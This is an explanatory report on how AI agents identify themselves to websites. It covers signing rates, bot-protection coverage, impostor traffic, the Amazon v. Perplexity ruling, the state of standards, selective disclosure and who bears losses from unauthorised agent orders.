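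Arkose has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells Agent Trust Manager, which it says determines intent "by behavior" rather than inferring it from identity. Such a product looks more useful when signatures are rare. Meta is also an Arkose customer, and Arkose describes Meta's agent, Muse, as a good agent that doesn't disclose itself. Arkose published shares and multiples without the underlying counts, and "legitimate" is its own judgment. Some of the unsigned agents may have identified themselves in a weaker way, through the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or other program sending a request.

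In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, independent researchers found much the same pattern in product documents for 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local IP addresses, so their visits looked like a person's.

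The researchers read documents and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may still disclose that they are software. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the company that deploys the agent. If the manufacturer built Dana's assistant on one of these platforms, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the assistant tells Harlow that it is software.

Many agents have no identity of their own to disclose. NIST's *Back to the Future* calls it a "common pattern" for people to give agents their personal and work logins, though it gives no percentage. The surveys mentioned earlier suggest that shared keys are also common inside companies. Convenience explains much of this, since a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and an agent installed on an employee's computer can simply use the employee's account. NIST expects people to keep sharing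 logins with consumer agents until the secure method is also easy.

### Few websites check

Most websites don't seem to control automated visitors at all, let alone verify their signatures. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular sites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all ten got through at 65.3% of the sites and that only 2.4% had full protection. AI requests to login pages had meanwhile risen eightfold in six months.

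Websites that do check can leave the work to a security company. Cloudflare keeps the directory of verified bots described earlier, and Akamai (2026) says it is working with Visa to authenticate shopping agents through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. A shop that uses one of these services doesn't have to write cryptographic software, but it relies on the service's judgment about which agents are acceptable.

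A case from the security company Cequence shows what can happen without dependable identification. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week in October from attackers using the name of a popular consumer agent. They were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk on the sign-in page, and every attempt failed. These false visits outnumbered all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two.

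The second case was the reverse. A day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a telecoms company began receiving automated traffic that looked as if it came from an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put phones in shopping baskets.

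When a browser update came out, the telecoms company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but this traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours. The company concluded that a single operator was probably responsible and had updated all its machines together. It judged the traffic harmless and let it continue under observation, but it had no proof that any particular customer had authorised a visit.

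### Refusing every unsigned agent

A website could refuse agents that don't sign. Arkose's figures give a rough idea of the result. Out of 1,000 agent sessions, 774 would be legitimate and 226 would not. The table assumes that none of the 226 has a valid signature, and compares the current signing rate with a hypothetical future in which most legitimate agents sign.

| | 2.3% of legitimate sessions signed | 90% of legitimate sessions signed |
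|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and signed | 18 | 697 |
| Legitimate but unsigned | 756 | 77 |
| Not legitimate | 226 | 226 |
| Chance that an unsigned session is not legitimate | 23% | About 75% |

At the current signing rate, the website would turn away more than three legitimate agents for every malicious one if it rejected unsigned agents. A missing signature barely raises the probability that an agent is malicious, from 22.6% to 23%. If 90% of legitimate sessions were signed, a missing signature would be a strong reason for suspicion.

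The effect on a typical business is still small, however. Only about one in 5,200 sessions in Arkose's data came from a named AI agent, so a site would get 1,000 agent sessions in roughly 5.2 million visits. Refusing 756 legitimate ones would affect about one visit in 6,900, which few managers would notice. The effect may not stay small, because Muse's sessions grew more than thirtyfold in September.

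The rule would also be unfair in practice. A website can refuse an unsigned agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent, and Muse looks like Chrome. Websites would be most likely to turn away agents that openly give their names but haven't adopted signatures.

Instinct, a personal agent that keeps changing its device fingerprint and moving between home and mobile networks, looked medium or high risk in 96.8% of its sessions. Arkose linked none of these sessions to an attack, but a filter that judged agents by appearance would have rejected nearly all of Instinct's users.

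### Why neither side goes first

For an agent's operator, signing is worthwhile only if enough websites reward it. Some websites might let a signed agent skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out, but others will use the signature to block it. Ignoring the cost of the software, signing helps an agent finish more tasks if:

w × g > b × l

Here w is the share of websites that welcome signed agents, g is how much being welcomed raises an agent's chance of finishing a task, b is the share of websites that block any agent they recognise, and l is the chance that the agent would have finished its task on a blocking site if it had stayed anonymous.

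Suppose that 20% of websites welcome signed agents and raise their chance of success by 10 percentage points, while 5% block them. Suppose also that an anonymous agent would succeed 90% of the time on the sites that block signed agents. Signing then adds 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 percentage points to the agent's overall success rate and subtracts 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how signing can lower an agent's success rate even when four times as many websites welcome signed agents as block them, because a block makes the task fail and a welcome only makes success a little more likely.

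The test of Cloudflare's free bot controls described earlier also suggests this, since the controls stopped only the one agent listed in Cloudflare's directory.

Websites may also see little reason to add a signature check. At current rates, it would recognise about 23 of every 1,000 legitimate agents, and the website would still have to pay for another method to recognise the remaining 977.

Operators have one reason to sign that doesn't depend on special treatment. If the agent that attackers impersonated in October had signed every request, and the marketplace had checked the signatures, the marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 false visits without harming the agent's real users. This works only if an agent signs consistently, so ChatGPT agent's signing rate of 78.4% is not yet enough.

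Large recipients can also make senders adopt a standard, as Google and Yahoo did when they required bulk email senders to use DMARC. Adoption is simplest when one company controls both sides. Dana's finance department can require her assistant to sign payment requests starting next Monday, whatever other websites do. NIST says that companies can already use OAuth and SPIFFE for much of this, but that services dealing with consumers' agents have little or no control over how those agents identify themselves.

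### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that did not identify itself. The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The Assistant can work inside the user's password-protected Amazon account.

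Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Comet Assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

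Amazon complained that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refused to stop when asked (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). In April 2026, Perplexity told an appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026). Perplexity has argued more generally that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch material for a user.

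Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whose permission counts. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of users' Amazon accounts while the case continued. It thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if the account holders had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order eight days later.

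On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. It held that Perplexity itself does not "access" Amazon's computers through the Assistant, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). On this view, the user visits the store, using Comet as a tool. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

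The ruling concerns only a temporary order, not the final outcome, and the court limited it to the facts then before it, without setting broader principles for AI agents (Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*). A court might rule differently if an agent ran entirely on its operator's computers, as OpenAI's dots do, because the operator's machine would then contact the shop.

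The decision makes hacking law a weaker threat against an operator like Perplexity, so such operators are under less legal pressure to identify their agents. It doesn't stop Amazon from trying to detect and block agents, and it doesn't give agents a general right to hide. Better credentials would not have settled the dispute. Amazon could have used a signature to identify which visits to block, and proof of the customer's consent would not have satisfied a shop that wanted to decide for itself whether to allow agents.

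### The state of the standards

No single organisation is responsible for the whole problem. The main efforts cover different parts of it and are at different stages.

| Organisation | Work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Signed web requests, agent registries, workload identities and OAuth records of who acts for whom | The agent-specific parts are mostly drafts |
| OpenID Foundation | CIBA, for asking a person's approval on another device; AuthZEN, a common way for a service to ask separate policy software whether to allow an action | Published specifications |
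| FIDO Alliance | Login credentials for agents, tied to their users' identities; also AP2 | The credential work is at an early stage, according to NIST |
| NIST | A demonstration of how companies can use existing standards for agents | Planned |

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published on 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence and asked for comments by 2 April. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the centre would build working examples in its laboratories with products already on the market, then publish a practical guide for companies. NIST doesn't intend to invent a new protocol.

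According to Galluzzo's description of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Some came from companies with a commercial interest, such as SpruceID, which makes software for digital wallets and credentials (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously, without deadlines (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence). Galluzzo's description still calls the demonstration "planned".

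The guide should be useful to Dana's finance department, which can decide how agents inside the company identify themselves. It will probably be less useful to Harlow's online shop, which has to deal with whatever agents its customers use.

### The cost of incompatible systems

Until common standards arrive, recipients may have to support several systems. Suppose ten AI companies each use their own method to identify agents, and 1,000 suppliers want to accept all ten. Together, the suppliers must build and maintain 10,000 connections. With one shared method, each AI company and supplier would implement it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. A large retailer can afford ten connections, but a small foundry would probably support one or two and reject agents that use other methods.

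Agents already differ in which protocols they support. In the AI Agent Index, 20 of the 30 agents supported MCP, the common way to connect agents to tools. Only six supported A2A, the protocol that uses Agent Cards, and all six were business platforms. A supplier that required a signed Agent Card would exclude the other 24.

Supporting more systems can also weaken security. If Harlow accepts four kinds of credential for the same order, a fraudster needs to fake only the weakest. Harlow could reduce this risk by giving each kind its own spending limit, so that an agent identified only by its operator's signature could ask for a quote but couldn't order €48,000 of castings on credit.

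An intermediary such as Akamai can accept many formats and give the shop one simple answer. This saves the shop a lot of work but gives the intermediary considerable influence over which agents can do business.

### Privacy and gatekeeping

Critics of agent identification worry that it will help websites track people and help powerful companies exclude competitors. Daniel Gillmor's example of a consumer group checking prices, described earlier, raises both concerns.

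Selective disclosure answers part of the privacy objection. It lets Dana's assistant reveal some statements in a credential and withhold others, while Harlow can still verify the signature. One common method works as follows:

1. The manufacturer lists separate statements about Dana and her assistant, such as her name, her employer, her role and the assistant's limit.
2. It adds a different random value to each statement and hashes each result.
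3. It signs the list of hashes and gives the assistant the signed list, the statements and the random values.
4. The assistant sends Harlow the signed list, but only the employer and the limit with their random values.
5. Harlow hashes those two statements with their random values and finds the results in the signed list.

Harlow can't learn anything useful from the remaining hashes, because the random values prevent it from testing guesses about Dana's name. But if the assistant shows the same signed list to two suppliers, they can compare lists and discover that they have the same customer. The manufacturer can prevent this by issuing a batch of credentials and having the assistant use each one only once, as long as the assistant's public key also changes each time. Dana can withhold statements, but Harlow can refuse to sell unless it gets all of them.

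Open key directories address the gatekeeping objection. With Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes its key on its own website without needing anyone's permission, so a student with a domain name can make an agent just as recognisable as OpenAI's. Anyone can also run a registry.

However, websites still decide which agents to admit, and many will leave the decision to a security company's default settings. A new agent that isn't on the company's list could be shut out of thousands of websites at once. The objection therefore still largely holds unless these companies publish their criteria and let operators appeal.

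Websites could also ask for identification less often. In Cequence's October sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. A shop that identified agents only before these actions would leave most visits anonymous, including those of Gillmor's price checkers. Cequence advises saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account.

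### Who pays when a recipient trusts the wrong agent

Suppose Harlow receives an order in Dana's name and sends €48,000 of pump housings, with payment due in 30 days. The manufacturer then refuses to pay, saying nobody authorised the order.

In common-law countries such as the US and England, the answer would depend largely on agency law, which deals with people who act for others. A principal is bound by what it actually authorised. It can also be bound through apparent authority, if its own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. The agent's claim alone is not enough, so the line "sent by Dana's AI assistant" would not make the manufacturer liable.

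Software isn't a legal person, so a court might treat the assistant as a tool of the manufacturer and not as an agent in the legal sense. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted, already lets software form contracts even if no person reviews them. Courts have little experience with AI agents that exceed their instructions, but the same reasoning suggests these results:

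| What happened | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The assistant ordered within its authority | The manufacturer owes the price |
| The assistant exceeded a private limit, after the manufacturer had told Harlow that it places the company's orders | The manufacturer |
| The assistant exceeded a limit stated in the credential it gave Harlow | Harlow, because it could have read the limit |
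| An impostor ordered from a lookalike address | Harlow, unless it can recover the goods |
| A thief used the assistant's genuine key | Unclear; it may depend on how well the manufacturer protected the key and how soon it warned Harlow |

The second and third rows give the manufacturer a good reason to put the assistant's limits in a credential. If Harlow can read a limit, it will find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed a larger order was authorised.

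If the finance officer pays a fraudster by bank transfer, there is usually no such argument. The manufacturer itself told the bank to pay, so it normally bears any loss it can't recover.

Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that an online business usually bears the loss from a misused agent, and that the law is unsettled. He said this uncertainty was making some companies less willing to let agents log in. Arkose offers its business clients a $1 million warranty against certain attacks, but the warranty doesn't cover an agent that carries out a task a customer requested and the business's policy allowed.

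Evidence for these disputes may become harder to find. Meta plans to add end-to-end encryption to Muse, so even Meta won't be able to see what a user told the agent to do. This protects users' privacy, but if a customer denies ordering something, neither the shop nor Meta will have a record of the instruction. A mandate signed by the customer would provide that record without exposing the rest of the conversation.

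Rules about who bears fraud losses can also affect what companies adopt. In 3-D Secure, a card issuer asks the customer to confirm an online payment. Shops have a reason to use this extra check because it generally moves the loss from a fraudulent purchase to the issuer. A similar rule for purchases by agents would give Harlow a reason to check mandates and operators a reason to supply them, but card issuers would be unwise to accept the loss based on a signature that identifies only the AI company.
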